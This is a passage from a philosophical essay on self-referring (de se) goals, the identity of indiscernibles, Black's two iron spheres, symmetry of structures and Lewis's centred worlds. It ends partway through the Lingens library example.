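# Symmetric duplicates, indiscernible worlds and goals that refer to oneself

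## Background: exact likeness, symmetry and goals that mention oneself

A self-referring goal is one whose content mentions its owner, such as "that I be well fed", "that my children prosper" or "fill my store". Philosophers call such goals *de se*, Latin for "of oneself". They cause no trouble in ordinary surroundings, but they become puzzling in a world that contains an exact twin of the owner, surrounded by exact twins of everything the owner cares about, because most of the ways people tell "mine" from "yours" stop working there.

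Suppose a village has two grain stores. Ana owns the one by the river, Ben owns the one by the road, and each has the goal "fill my store". They use the same words for different buildings, so the words alone don't determine which building Ana should fill. That also depends on facts about Ana, such as that she holds the deed to the river store and knows that she is the person named on it. "My" is an indexical, which Braun (2001), in *Indexicals*, defines roughly as an expression whose reference can shift from context to context. For example, "you" refers to Ana when Ben is talking to her and to Ben when she answers.

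Ana could replace her goal with "fill the river store", which has no indexical, but that is a different goal. If she learned tomorrow that a clerk had mixed up the deeds and the road store was hers, she would walk to the road under the old goal but stay at the river under the new one. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) makes a parallel point about belief. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I".

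Decision theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. Ana's might assign 1 to every state in which the river store is full and 0 to all the others. This function contains no "my" because whoever wrote it had already worked out which store was Ana's and specified that one.

### Exact likeness

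That step relied on a difference between the stores. To describe a world without such a difference, philosophers distinguish qualitative properties, which can be stated without naming any particular individual, from non-qualitative ones. *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity* (Adams, 1979) gives the example of being a homeowner, which is qualitative, and owning the house at 1011 Rose Avenue, Ann Arbor, which is not, because it involves that particular house. Relational properties can be qualitative too, such as being two miles from an iron sphere. Adams thinks the distinction is clear enough to work with, though not beyond doubt. Two things are indiscernible when they share all their qualitative properties, including relational ones.

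Leibniz held that no two things are ever indiscernible. His principle, the identity of indiscernibles, rules out things that differ only in being two. In symbols:

∀x ∀y [ ∀F (Fx ↔ Fy) → x = y ]

The identity of indiscernibles is the principle that if x and y have exactly the same properties, then x and y are one thing. How much it claims depends on what counts as a property. If "being identical with a" counts, the principle has a short proof, which Rodriguez-Pereyra (2006) sets out in *How not to trivialise the Identity of Indiscernibles*. Suppose a and b share all their properties. Since a has the property of being identical with a, b has it too, so b is a. The proof is valid but establishes next to nothing. In Black's (1952) dialogue, *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, one speaker offers this proof and the other replies that "a is a" is "a useless tautology", and that the principle has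 shrunk to the truism that different things are different.

A serious version must exclude such properties. Rodriguez-Pereyra (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, distinguishes several versions, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| No two things can share all their... | Standing |
|---|---|
| properties, "being identical with a" included | trivially true |
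| non-trivialising properties | the weakest version with any content |
| qualitative properties | stronger, and the main subject of dispute |
| intrinsic qualitative properties (those a thing has regardless of its surroundings) | strongest; two drink cans fresh off one production line might refute it |

Two things can differ in a non-trivialising property only by differing in how they are. Some of these properties are defined by reference to particular individuals, such as being next to the Eiffel Tower. In a world containing Paris and an exact copy of it, with a kiosk beside each tower, the kiosks might share every qualitative property, yet only one would stand next to the Eiffel Tower. Belonging to Ana is another such property, so her store and her twin's can match in every quality but differ in ownership.

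The qualitative version matters most for self-referring goals. If it is true, every store fits some description that nothing else in its world fits, and Ana could in principle replace "my store" with that description, though it might be very long. Leibniz thought that the full concept of an individual is infinitely complex, so only God could grasp it distinctly. If the principle is false, there could be a store that no description singles out. The standard counterexample is Black's imaginary universe, which contains only two exactly similar iron spheres.

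Haecceitism, the view that the world could have been different without differing in any quality, is easily confused with the denial of Leibniz's principle. Cowling (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism*, gives the example of twins who swap birth order without changing any qualitative feature of the world. A haecceitist counts the swap as a further possibility, while an anti-haecceitist counts it as the same possibility described differently. Leibniz's principle concerns things inside a single world, whereas haecceitism concerns differences between whole possibilities. A person can reject both haecceitism and Leibniz's principle, because "There are two spheres exactly alike" is itself a qualitative description, as Rodriguez-Pereyra points out. Someone who believes that the qualitative facts fix all the facts may therefore still believe in the two spheres.

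### Symmetry on four points

Mathematics offers a more exact way to say that a world contains twins. For example, suppose four grain stores stand at the corners of a rectangle three miles long and two miles wide. The model consists of the four points and the distances between them. It doesn't include compass directions or the letters that label the stores for the reader.

```
A ----- 3 ----- B
|               |
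2               2
|               |
D ----- 3 ----- C
```

A symmetry, or automorphism, is a rearrangement of the things in a model that leaves its whole structure unchanged. Here that means preserving every distance. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the four points, four do this.

| Symmetry | A goes to | B goes to | C goes to | D goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | A | B | C | D |
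| Swap left and right | B | A | D | C |
| Swap top and bottom | D | C | B | A |
| Half-turn | C | D | A | B |

Swapping A and B while leaving C and D in place is not a symmetry, because a symmetry has to keep each point at the same distance from its neighbours. A starts two miles from D, but the swap moves it to B's position, which is diagonally opposite D and about 3.6 miles away.

The orbit of a point is the set of points the symmetries can move it to. On the plain rectangle, all four corners form one orbit. If we paint A and B red and require symmetries to preserve colour, the only symmetries left are leaving everything in place and swapping left with right. The orbits are then {A, B} and {C, D}. If we paint only A, the only symmetry left is the one that moves nothing, so each corner is its own orbit.

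Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, prove that two objects in a finite structure fit exactly the same one-place descriptions, in a language without names, if and only if they share an orbit, meaning that some symmetry carries one to the other. The rectangle illustrates the harder half of the proof, from shared descriptions to a symmetry. The fullest description of A without names includes a neighbour at two miles, another at three, a third across the diagonal, and the distances between these neighbours. B fits that description too. Matching A with B, and each of A's neighbours with the neighbour of B that plays the same part (D with C, B with A, C with D), gives the left-right swap. The other half, that objects related by a symmetry always fit the same descriptions, also holds in infinite structures.

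A and B are still two points, because they are three miles apart and neither is three miles from itself. Caulton and Butterfield call such objects weakly discernible. The relation shows that there are two of them, but not which is which. Caulton and Butterfield also note that a haecceitist who counts "being A" among the properties to preserve will accept only the symmetry that leaves every point where it is. Whether the rectangle contains twins therefore depends on whether "being this one" is part of its structure, and much of the later argument about "mine" depends on the same question.

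Symmetries act on states of a model as well as on its points. If each store is either full or empty, there are 16 states. The four states with exactly one full store form a single orbit. The six with two full stores form three orbits, depending on whether the full stores share a long side, a short side or a diagonal. There are seven orbits in total. A utility function is invariant if it gives the same value to any two states related by a symmetry, so we can choose only seven values independently for an invariant function on this model, compared with 16 for an unrestricted one. "Fill as many stores as possible" and "fill two stores on a diagonal" are both invariant. "Fill A" is not, because it gives 1 to the state with only A full and 0 to the state with only B full.

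### Three situations with twins in them

Writers on duplication describe cases that look alike and differ in what they do to the word "my".

Adams imagines universes that stay perfectly symmetrical about a central point, line or plane throughout their history, and others that repeat for ever in every direction "like a monstrous three-dimensional wallpaper pattern". In such a universe, Ana's twin has a village, neighbours and a past exactly like hers, so any qualitative description that fits Ana also fits her twin.

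**Exact copies without a symmetry.** Philosophers call things duplicates if they are exactly alike inside. Duplicates can have different surroundings, so Cowling distinguishes "duplicate" from "indiscernible". If Ana is in a sealed room above a bakery and an exact copy of her is in a matching room above a bank, no symmetry maps one room to the other, because it would also have to map the bakery to the bank. "The woman above the bakery" picks out only Ana, but she may not know that she is that woman. Similarly, Perry's lost hiker wrote the guidebook to the wilderness he is standing in but cannot tell which of three lakes is in front of him. This is called self-locating uncertainty, and it can remain after someone has learned everything about the world as a whole.

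**Copies that start alike and then diverge.** Adams supposes that he has a twin whose life matches his until they are 27, when he dreams of a dragon with ten horns and his twin dreams of one with seven. Their histories are symmetrical only up to that night. Afterward, "the one who dreamed of ten horns" singles out one man, but it is much less clear that the description does so when they are 22. Adams argues that two existing people cannot be distinct because of something that has not happened yet, and that the other twin could just as well have had the ten-horned dream. An anti-haecceitist will object to the last claim, since the two outcomes differ only in who has which dream. The example also requires, as Adams says, a world whose past does not determine its future, because otherwise twins with matching pasts would have matching dreams.

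### Three ways for the goal to fail

A self-referring goal can break down at different points, and a remedy for one breakdown may do nothing for another.

The word "me" in a goal may fail to refer. When one speaker in Black's dialogue says "Consider one of the spheres, *a*", the other objects that nobody has done anything to attach the name to either sphere. He says that you cannot name a spider in the garden just by thinking, and must catch one or describe one uniquely. Adams replies that a person standing on one of two twin globes can say "this globe is not that one" and mean something true, even if the globes have no qualitative difference. This favours Adams in the case of goals, because the owner of a goal is always inside the world, but someone who writes down another agent's goal from outside lacks that advantage.

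Even if "me" refers, a ranking of whole worlds may be unable to express a goal that mentions oneself. Suppose Ana and her twin are alike in every respect except that one has a full store and the other an empty one. Ana cares a great deal which store is hers. But swapping the two women leaves the world qualitatively the same, so an anti-haecceitist has only one world to rank and gives it one number. Perry's two lost campers show the corresponding gap in belief. They trust the same guidebook and mark all the same sentences true, but disagree about where they are. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, discussed desire as well as belief, and the solution associated with him is to rank centred worlds, which are worlds with an individual and a time marked in them. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that Lewis's account misrepresents desires about outcomes in which the desirer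 does not exist. Cappelen and Dever (2013) went further and called the whole topic of essential indexicals an illusion, though according to *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, Perry has since answered them decisively. The dispute is partly about whether indexicals pose a problem of their own or an instance of a wider one about names and belief, but on either view a single number for the whole world is not enough to guide Ana.

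Finally, the goal may no longer apply once the agent changes its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that adopts a better model when its utility function is defined on the states of the old one. An agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If its new quantum model has no atoms as basic objects, the old function assigns no value to anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent that is part of its world must also appear in its own model. A self-referring goal therefore needs two counterparts in the new model, one for the store and one for its owner. De Blanc's method of translating goals, which he tries out on a model of a corridor, uses only the structure of the two models and ignores the labels on their states.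 On the plain rectangle, structure alone gives no reason to treat A rather than B as the corner that used to be "mine".

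## Black's two iron spheres: is there one object or two?

We stipulated that there were four stores on the rectangle, and anyone who accepts Leibniz's principle, the identity of indiscernibles, can object to that. On Leibniz's view, stores that match in every quality are a single store, so nobody needs to ask which one is "mine". Most of the modern argument about this concerns the universe of two iron spheres that Black described in 1952, in a dialogue between A, who accepts the principle, and B, who rejects it.

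### The dialogue

After B dismisses the short proof as a tautology, A argues that we can discover that there are two things only by finding a quality or relation that one has and the other lacks. If two things matched in every way, no test could show that there were two, and A holds that a claim no test could support is meaningless. If such claims had meaning, he says, B might have nine hands where he seems to have one, and neither of them could ever find out.

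Black's character B answers with a counterexample. Suppose the universe had contained nothing but two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature, colour and so on. Each would have every quality and relation that the other had. If that is logically possible, two things can share all their properties, and the principle of the identity of indiscernibles is false.

A looks for a difference in distance: each sphere is some way from the other but at no distance from itself, so each seems to have a relation that the other lacks. B replies that each sphere is two miles from the centre of a sphere a mile across, and each is in the same place as itself, so the two match here too. A then says that the spheres at least occupy different places. B answers that in this universe the only reason to call the places different is that different things occupy them, so A would first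 have to show in some other way that the spheres differ.

Next A objects that talk of miles makes no sense without a ruler, so the universe must contain a third thing. B doesn't mind adding things as long as the universe stays symmetrical. He imagines a plane with everything on one side exactly duplicated at an equal distance on the other. This universe can hold rulers, weighing machines and even the Battle of Waterloo, with two Napoleons surrendering at the same moment in different places.

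A doubts that the inhabitants would believe in the second Napoleon, and thinks they would do better to suppose that space has an unusual geometry, in which a man who walks straight towards the "mirror" ends up back where he started. A also asks what happens to a man's body as he crosses the plane, since it would have to change shape to preserve the symmetry, and B admits that he hadn't thought of that. A then points out that if one Napoleon has his heart on the left, his mirror twin has it on the right, which looks like a real difference.

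Whether this counts as a qualitative difference depends on what belongs to the structure of the world. If the structure consists only of distances, reflection is a symmetry and the two Napoleons share an orbit. If it also includes a distinction between left-handed and right-handed things, reflection is not a symmetry and A is right. B accepts the point for people but not for spheres, and replaces the plane of symmetry with a centre of symmetry. Every event then has a duplicate at an equal distance on the opposite side of the centre, and B says that twins in this universe would have the same handedness.

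That is wrong in three dimensions. Sending every point straight through a centre reverses left and right, up and down, and front and back. An odd number of reversals turns a right hand into a left hand, so the second Napoleon's heart is still on the wrong side. A half-turn about a line reverses only two directions, so a right hand stays a right hand. B should have chosen a universe symmetrical about a line, one of the kinds Adams lists. The problem doesn't arise for the two spheres, because a sphere's mirror image is just like the sphere.

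A finally returns to verifiability and says that a universe of twins is not verifiably different from one without them. B replies that two similar magnetic poles close together produce a characteristic field, from which we can tell that there are two even if nobody can examine them separately. Similarly, astronomers might detect two exactly similar distant stars by their combined gravity. In these cases we verify that the whole arrangement has two members without finding anything that belongs to one member alone. A objects that an observer who approached the stars would have one on the left and one on the right. B agrees, but says that the observer's arrival would change the universe by giving the stars new relations.

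B's answer refutes A's claim that it is meaningless to say how many things there are unless they differ, but it doesn't show that the two-sphere universe is possible. B says that he is only describing a case, not proving anything, and that A must find a hidden contradiction in the description. Many of B's later opponents grant that he has described something coherent but deny that it contains two spheres.

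### One sphere in a different space

Hacking (1975), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, argues that imaginary universes can neither refute nor establish the principle. We can describe some of them as containing two indiscernible things, but we never have to. He makes the case through an exchange between K, who speaks for Kant, and L, who speaks for Leibniz, about a universe that K describes as two exactly similar drops of water.

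L says that the universe contains one drop. K points out that every drop in his universe is ten diameters from a drop, which seems false if there is only one. L replies that if distances are relations between objects, K has to establish that there are two drops before he can appeal to the distance between them. K could avoid this by treating space as existing independently of the things in it. He would then have to say that a universe where both drops move through empty space at the same velocity is different from one where both are at rest, which few people would now accept.

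K adds detail to the universe, and L redescribes each addition using only one drop. If each drop reflects a drop on its surface, L says one drop reflects itself. If the drops move together, form a figure eight and merge, L says one drop splits for an instant and then closes up. Hacking grants that a collision sounds simpler, but he thinks this is only because we are more used to collisions. L treats repetition in time the same way. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined four sounds repeating for ever, and L says each sound occurs once, in circular time.

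Adams applies the idea to space on Hacking's behalf. Black's universe might contain a single globe in a space so tightly curved that a traveller who goes two diameters in a straight line returns to the same globe. On this view, that description and Black's description of two globes represent the same possible reality, and there is no fact about how many globes it contains.

A simple loop doesn't quite match Black's universe. On a loop two miles round, a traveller going straight would meet the sphere every two miles forever, whereas in Black's universe they would meet the other sphere after two miles and then nothing. Folding space about a line halfway between the spheres matches better. Each point and its twin become one point, and a straight path from the sphere returns to it once before running off into empty space. But the geometry is odd along the fold, where half a turn takes a traveller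 all the way round. Hacking could reply that a universe without travellers has no facts about where they would end up.

Adams gives two replies of his own. One is that Black doesn't need absolute space, because it is enough if some spatial relations are basic facts, for example that a straight Euclidean path leads from one globe to another exactly like it. This works only if the geometry of a universe doesn't depend on how many objects it contains or on which laws describe them most simply. Adams says he is inclined to reject those assumptions, so he doesn't rely on this reply.

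Adams puts more weight on the difference in number between a universe with two globes and a universe with one. He sees no reason why that couldn't be a difference in its own right. Black's universe is then a clear case in which there would be two things with the same qualities, and the distance between the globes isn't meant to explain why there are two. He thinks the intuition is strongest for someone who lives on one of the globes. He qualifies this in a footnote, where he doubts that physical objects are basic features of reality and is more confident that there could be two indiscernible minds than two indiscernible globes.

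Muller (2015), in *The Rise of Relationals*, sides with Adams against Hacking, arguing that two globes in flat space and one globe in curved space are two possible worlds with different spatial structures. A traveller might not know which world he was in, but that is a fact about his knowledge. Muller adds that the distance between two points in an ordinary mathematical space is zero exactly when they are the same point, even if the space closes on itself. The single globe would therefore be zero miles from itself, even though it would lie on a two-mile loop.

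Both Hacking's redescription and Adams's reply depend on intuitions about what counts as a real difference. Adams therefore also argues from a case nobody disputes. There could be two globes that are alike except for a small chemical impurity in one. They differ, so the identity of indiscernibles allows them. It would be strange if the same universe without the impurity were impossible. Rodriguez-Pereyra objects that the step from almost exact likeness to exact likeness either lacks support or has support that would prove the conclusion without it. The argument is still a difficulty for Hacking, who has to say that removing a speck of impurity can make it false that there are two globes.

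### One sphere in two places

It is also possible to count only one sphere without changing the space. According to the bundle theory, a thing such as a sphere consists entirely of its properties, and those properties are universals, which many things can share. Philosophers commonly took Black's spheres to refute this theory, since two spheres with the same universals would be the same bundle. In *The Bundle Theory of Substance and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, O'Leary-Hawthorne (1995) replied that a universal such as redness can be wholly present in two places at once, so a bundle of universals can be too. On this view, Black's universe contains one sphere, which is two miles from itself.

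The dispute has continued in new dialogues between A and B. *The Rumble in the Bundle* recounts how A adopted the bundle theory in a 1997 dialogue by Zimmerman and lost again. In *Bundle Theory and the Identity of Indiscernibles* (Swenson and Rettler 2019), A answers the published criticisms before B raises a new one.

*Back to Black* (Calosi and Varzi, 2016) is the dialogue that matters most for counting. B begins by saying that if indiscernible molecules are one molecule in many places, a universe with a small drop of water and a universe with an ocean might each contain a single molecule. A replies that the number of things and the amount of stuff are separate measures. On A's view, the ocean contains more water because its one molecule is more widely present, but it doesn't contain more molecules.

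B then asks how A can tell a universe in which one sphere is in two places from a universe in which it is in one. A can't appeal to the places, since he has already said that places are only relations between things. He can say that in one universe a sphere is at a distance from a sphere. But that is just as true if there are two spheres, and A refused to count it as a difference when B used it. If he still refuses, a sphere in two places is the same as a sphere in one place, and the theory adds nothing to simply denying that there could be two spheres. If he now counts it, he also has to accept that B's universe of twins differs from a universe without them.

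Calosi and Varzi have shown that A can't hold B to a stricter standard than himself, but not that "one sphere at a distance from itself" is incoherent. A bundle theorist could accept such distances as basic facts and admit that the choice between one sphere and two depends on the bundle theory. Black's universe would then give no independent support to Leibniz's principle.

### Three defences and twenty spheres

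Hawley (2009), in *Identity and Indiscernibility*, proposed that participants in the debate should first describe how the qualities are arranged, without assuming how many things there are, and only then argue about the number. Hawley distinguishes three ways of defending the principle against an example like Black's, and Muller sets them out as follows.

| Defence | What Black's universe contains |
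|---|---|
| Identity | one sphere |
| Discerning | two spheres that differ in some overlooked respect |
| Summing | one scattered object, which is not a sphere and has no spheres as parts |

Hawley adds the Summing Defence, in which one scattered object fills both spherical regions, but the regions don't correspond to parts of it. This avoids a sphere that is two miles from itself, but requires a large, visibly divided object that has no parts. Hawley concludes that no response is entirely satisfactory. Rodriguez-Pereyra describes a further proposal, by Shiver, that there are three spheres. One has no location and is made up of all the qualities that the other two share, and those two differ in their locations.

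Della Rocca's *Two Spheres, Twenty Spheres, and the Identity of Indiscernibles* (2005) argues that if two spheres can be distinct with nothing to explain it, we have no principled way to deny that each region contains ten exactly similar spheres, twenty in all. Della Rocca finds this absurd and concludes that we should accept Leibniz's principle.

Weighing the spheres would rule out some versions of the idea that several occupy the same place. Ten spheres that each had their own iron would weigh ten times as much as one. To escape detection, the extra spheres would have to share the same iron, and then it is hard to see what would make them ten spheres rather than one. Della Rocca argues that someone who allows unexplained distinctness has no right to ask for an answer. His argument relies on a demand that every fact have an explanation, and Rodriguez-Pereyra notes that not everyone will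 accept so strong a demand. Della Rocca later defended a related demand against criticism from Robin Jeshion in *The Identity of Indiscernibles and the Articulability of Concepts*, saying that it is natural to ask for an explanation of certain features of our concepts of an object and of a region of space.

### How to count two without picking one

The most developed version of the Discerning Defence uses weak discernibility, which the previous section met on the rectangle. Quine introduced the idea, Simon Saunders applied it to physics, and Muller applies it to Black's spheres. Write D(x, y) for "x is two miles from y", measured between centres. Two facts hold in Black's universe:

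∃x ∃y D(x, y)

∀x ¬D(x, x)

Some sphere x is two miles from some sphere y, and no sphere is two miles from itself. If x and y were the same sphere, x would be two miles from itself. So x and y are different, and there are at least two spheres.

As with the rectangle, we can't use the relation to tell the spheres apart. Distance is the same in both directions, so any description based on it, such as "is two miles from a sphere", fits both. Black's two magnetic poles are a physical example, where the evidence supports only the claim that there are two.

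Muller excludes relations that involve identity because they would make the result trivial. Muller also excludes names and anything that breaks a symmetry of the arrangement. Suppose one sphere is at coordinates (0, 0, 0) and the other at (0, 2, 0), measured in miles. "Lies at the origin" then describes only the first sphere. If we shift both spheres back by two miles, it describes only the second, although their arrangement hasn't changed. Which sphere it describes therefore depends on the coordinates. Distance is allowed because the shift doesn't change it.

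Relations can also answer Della Rocca. Two spheres some distance apart have a relation to each other that neither has to itself, while ten spheres in the same place are at no distance from one another. Someone who requires distinct things to differ in some such relation can therefore accept two spheres and reject twenty. The two lines of logic above don't rule out twenty on their own, because they set only a minimum number of spheres. Muller says that a huge number of spheres in one place is logically possible and arguably contrary to the laws of nature, and that it is hard to decide whether it is metaphysically possible.

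Several philosophers think the proof is circular. Russell had already objected in 1903 that things must be two before they can stand in different relations, so the relations can't be what makes them two. French, Krause and Hawley press a similar point against weak discernibility. Muller answers that Black's description already includes the claim that there are two spheres, and that the distance relation shows something further, namely that they differ in quality as well as in number.

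Van Fraassen and Peschard doubt that this should be called "discernible", since both spheres are some distance from another sphere. Rodriguez-Pereyra accepts that the spheres are weakly discernible but says that Black's example still stands, because Black meant to show that two things could share all their qualitative properties, and the spheres do. This seems right. Black refutes the principle that two things must differ in their qualitative properties, and Muller saves a weaker principle that lets them differ in relations alone. Black's result is the relevant one for someone who wants to replace "my sphere" with a description, because no qualitative description fits only one of the spheres.

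Weak discernibility can't settle the dispute with the bundle theorist either, because the proof assumes that no sphere is two miles from itself. A sphere in two places two miles apart would violate that premise. Muller can say that the distance between a thing and itself, as mathematicians define distance, is always zero. The bundle theorist replies that she is using a different relation. Both sides' arguments are valid, but they disagree about whether the premise is true.

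### Work from 2024 to 2026

Philosophers have recently asked how far someone can accept the two spheres without accepting haecceitism. Alexander Roberts argued in 2024 that the two views are harder to separate than they look. According to Rodriguez-Pereyra, Roberts derives Leibniz's principle from anti-haecceitism and some assumptions about what is possible for individual objects. *Why I Am Not an Anti-Haecceitist* likewise argues that haecceitism follows if the principle is not necessarily true.

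The spheres show why haecceitism is tempting. Suppose that either sphere could have been the heavier one. Then there is one possibility in which this sphere is heavier and another in which that one is. The two possibilities have the same qualitative description and differ only in which sphere is heavier, which is the kind of difference that haecceitists believe in. An anti-haecceitist has to deny that either sphere could have been the heavier one, or deny that these are two possibilities. Roberts notes that some of his assumptions fail on certain views of what exists.

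Elgin (2025), in *Haeccities and the triviality of the identity of indiscernibles*, questions the short proof that opens Black's dialogue, which uses the property "being identical with a" to establish the identity of indiscernibles. If there are two indiscernible things, either the name "a" refers ambiguously to both, and the phrase doesn't express a single property, or something makes the name refer to only one. Elgin argues that in the second case the thing has a distinguishing feature, so it wasn't indiscernible from the other. Whether the principle is trivially true then depends on whether we can generalise over properties that we can't express. Zach Thornton proposes that two things are distinct because they could have differed in quality. This would allow Black's spheres to be two as long as one of them could have had Adams's impurity.

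In physics, Saunders holds that two electrons in a suitable joint state are weakly discernible because each has opposite spin to the other but not to itself. The method doesn't cover every state of elementary bosons, such as photons, and Saunders concludes that these are excitations of a field rather than objects in the same sense. *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality* (2025) reports Dieks's criticism that such relations can ground a difference in number only if they are physically relevant. *Quantum physics and the Identity of Indiscernibles* (Krause, 2026) argues that the principle can't hold in quantum physics because the ordinary logical notion of identity doesn't apply there. If Krause is right, it is a mistake to ask whether two such particles are one thing or two, as we do with the spheres.

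### Scoring three goals

The following example, which doesn't come from the literature, uses three goals. Under "as much iron as possible", a universe's score is its volume of iron in cubic miles. Under "as many spheres as possible", the score is the number of spheres. Under "my sphere intact", it is 1 if the sphere belonging to the goal's owner is undamaged and 0 if it isn't. A sphere a mile across has a volume of π/6, or about 0.52, cubic miles. The example assumes for now that a sphere has somehow been assigned to the owner.

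| Description of Black's universe | Iron | Spheres | My sphere intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spheres in ordinary space | 1.05 | 2 | 1 |
| One sphere in folded space | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| One sphere in two places | 1.05 or 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| One scattered object | 1.05 | 0 | no score |

The number of spheres changes with almost every description. Shiver's proposal would give 3 and Della Rocca's crowded universe would give 20. The amount of iron varies less, but folding space in half halves that too. If one sphere is in two places, the amount depends on whether we count the iron in each place, as A recommends in *Back to Black*, or count each portion once.

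A difference in scores wouldn't affect the agent's choices if every universe's score changed in proportion. But the one-sphere descriptions are available only while the spheres match exactly. In a universe like Black's, except that 0.01 cubic miles of sulphur replaces some of the iron in one sphere, the spheres differ, so Leibniz's principle allows two of them.

| Goal | How we describe the exact pair | Exact pair | One sphere impure | Better universe |
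|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | two spheres | 1.05 | 1.04 | exact pair |
| Iron | one sphere in folded space | 0.52 | 1.04 | one sphere impure |
| Spheres | two spheres | 2 | 2 | neither |
| Spheres | one sphere in folded space | 1 | 2 | one sphere impure |

Someone who wants iron and accepts the folded description should prefer the universe from which some of the iron is missing. This strange result gives a practical form to Adams's argument that a little sulphur shouldn't double the amount of iron. Hacking could answer that both descriptions of the exact pair are equally good. But then there is no answer to which universe has more iron until the agent picks a description, and the goal doesn't determine which to pick. A bundle theorist who adds up iron wherever it is present gets the sensible answer about iron, but still has to say that the impurity turned one sphere into two.

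"My sphere intact", by contrast, scores 1 in Black's universe whether there are two spheres or one, and whichever is the owner's, because every sphere there is intact. If both spheres crack in the same way, it scores 0, again however many there are. If only one cracks, the spheres differ, so defenders of the Identity Defence can agree with Black that there are two. The goal then scores 1 if the owner's sphere is the sound one and 0 if it is the cracked one, but no feature of the spheres before the crack determines which was the owner's. As with Ana and her twin, only a haecceitist can count these as two outcomes and score them differently.

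## Lewis's two gods and Quine's cat: wanting something for oneself in a fully known world

The goal "my sphere intact" was hard to express by scoring whole universes, because a universe with one cracked sphere is qualitatively the same whichever sphere the owner has. Lewis argued that whole worlds are the wrong things to score. His main example is two gods who know everything about their world except which of its inhabitants each of them is.

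### Two gods who know which world is theirs

One god lives on top of the tallest mountain in their world and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Both know exactly which possible world they inhabit. Lewis uses "proposition" to mean a set of possible worlds, so they know every true proposition. Yet while each knows that a god on the tallest mountain throws manna, neither knows whether he is that god.

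Lewis thinks this could happen, perhaps because the gods see every part of their world equally well and so can't tell where they are looking from. If one of them found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, but not a proposition, since he already knew all the true ones. Lewis says the god would "self-ascribe" the property of living on the tallest mountain, which means taking himself to have it. One god has this property and the other lacks it, so a god who learns that he has it doesn't narrow down which world he is in.

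The less familiar half of the example concerns desire. The gods find their world very good, so each wants to inhabit exactly that world. He wants every proposition that is true there to be true, and every other proposition to be false. But neither god much cares which god he is, and each would be as content to throw thunderbolts as manna. If one of them came to want the tallest mountain for himself, he would want something more, although there would be no further proposition for him to want to be true.

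No utility function on whole worlds can distinguish a god who doesn't care which mountain he lives on from a god who longs for the tallest mountain but would accept no other world. A function that gives 1 to this world and 0 to all the others fits both gods.

Lewis treats such desires like any others. He compares a crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who wants to live in a better part of town. Both want to be located somewhere, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob in ordinary space. People can also want a location in time. Lewis knows just as well on Monday as on Wednesday evening that he finishes the year's graduate admissions on Wednesday. But he wants to be living after admissions end, and he doesn't have that until Wednesday evening.

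### Quine's cat

The philosopher W. V. Quine had met the same problem in the case of a cat that is being chased by a dog and wants to get onto a roof. We might describe what the cat wants as the set of worlds in which it is on the roof, and what it fears as the set of worlds in which the dog has caught it. But some worlds contain many similar cats, dogs and roofs. In one of them, a cat like this one is on a roof while another is in a dog's jaws. Quine asked whether that world belongs to both sets.

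Quine suggested marking a point in each world. A centred world is a world with a marked point, and it is centred on a cat if the point is the centre of gravity of that cat's pineal gland. The troublesome world now gives several centred worlds. The cat wants those centred on a cat on a roof and fears those centred on a cat in a dog's jaws, and no centred world is of both kinds. Lewis would rather mark an inhabitant than a point, in case two cats could be in the same place at once. Quine didn't adopt the theory in the end, preferring to treat some attitudes as directed at patterns of stimulation and others at sentences.

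Write (w, i) for world w centred on inhabitant i, leaving times aside. Lewis shows that a set of centred worlds and a property carry the same information:

- Given a set of centred worlds, take the property of being someone on whom a member of the set is centred.
- Given a property, take all the centred worlds that are centred on someone who has it.

The translation works because of how Lewis defines his terms. Lewis treats a property as the set of all possible beings that have it, and each being lives in only one world, though similar beings may stand in for it in others. So once we know which being is at the centre, we also know which world it lives in.

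Suppose there are just two possible worlds, with two inhabitants each. The two worlds yield 2² = 4 propositions, while the four centred worlds yield 2⁴ = 16 properties. Only four of these properties treat the inhabitants of each world alike, and they correspond to the four propositions. The other twelve distinguish between people who share a world. Most things that people want for themselves are properties of this kind. Lewis's examples include being healthy, wealthy and wise, and visiting Swindon.

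### Lost in one of two libraries

When Lewis asks what happens to decision theory if we make this change, his answer is "very little". Probabilities and utilities used to attach to worlds and now attach to centred worlds. With finitely many of them, the expected utility of an act is

EU(act) = Σ P(w, i | act) × U(w, i)

where P(w, i | act) is the agent's probability, given that it chooses the act, of being i in world w. A god who knows his world gives all his probability to that world and divides it between the two mountains. If he doesn't care where he lives, both centres get the same utility. If he wants the tallest mountain, they don't. How to divide the probability when the candidates are exact copies is a separate problem, which arises with the copies in matching rooms.

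Lewis illustrates the theory with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac whom Perry invented. Lingens is lost in a library and has read a great deal, including a biography of himself, without realising he is its subject. He has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is on the sixth floor of Stanford's Main Library and has to go down to get out. The other is on a lower floor of the stacks at Harvard's Widener Library and has to go up. There are eight cases, depending on what each amnesiac does and which one Lingens is.

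| What the two amnesiacs do | Lingens is at Stanford | Lingens is at Widener |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Case 1: good | Case 3: bad |
| Stanford goes up, Widener goes down | Case 2: bad | Case 4: bad |
| Stanford goes down, Widener goes up | Case 5: good | Case 7: good |
| Both go up | Case 6: bad | Case 8: good |

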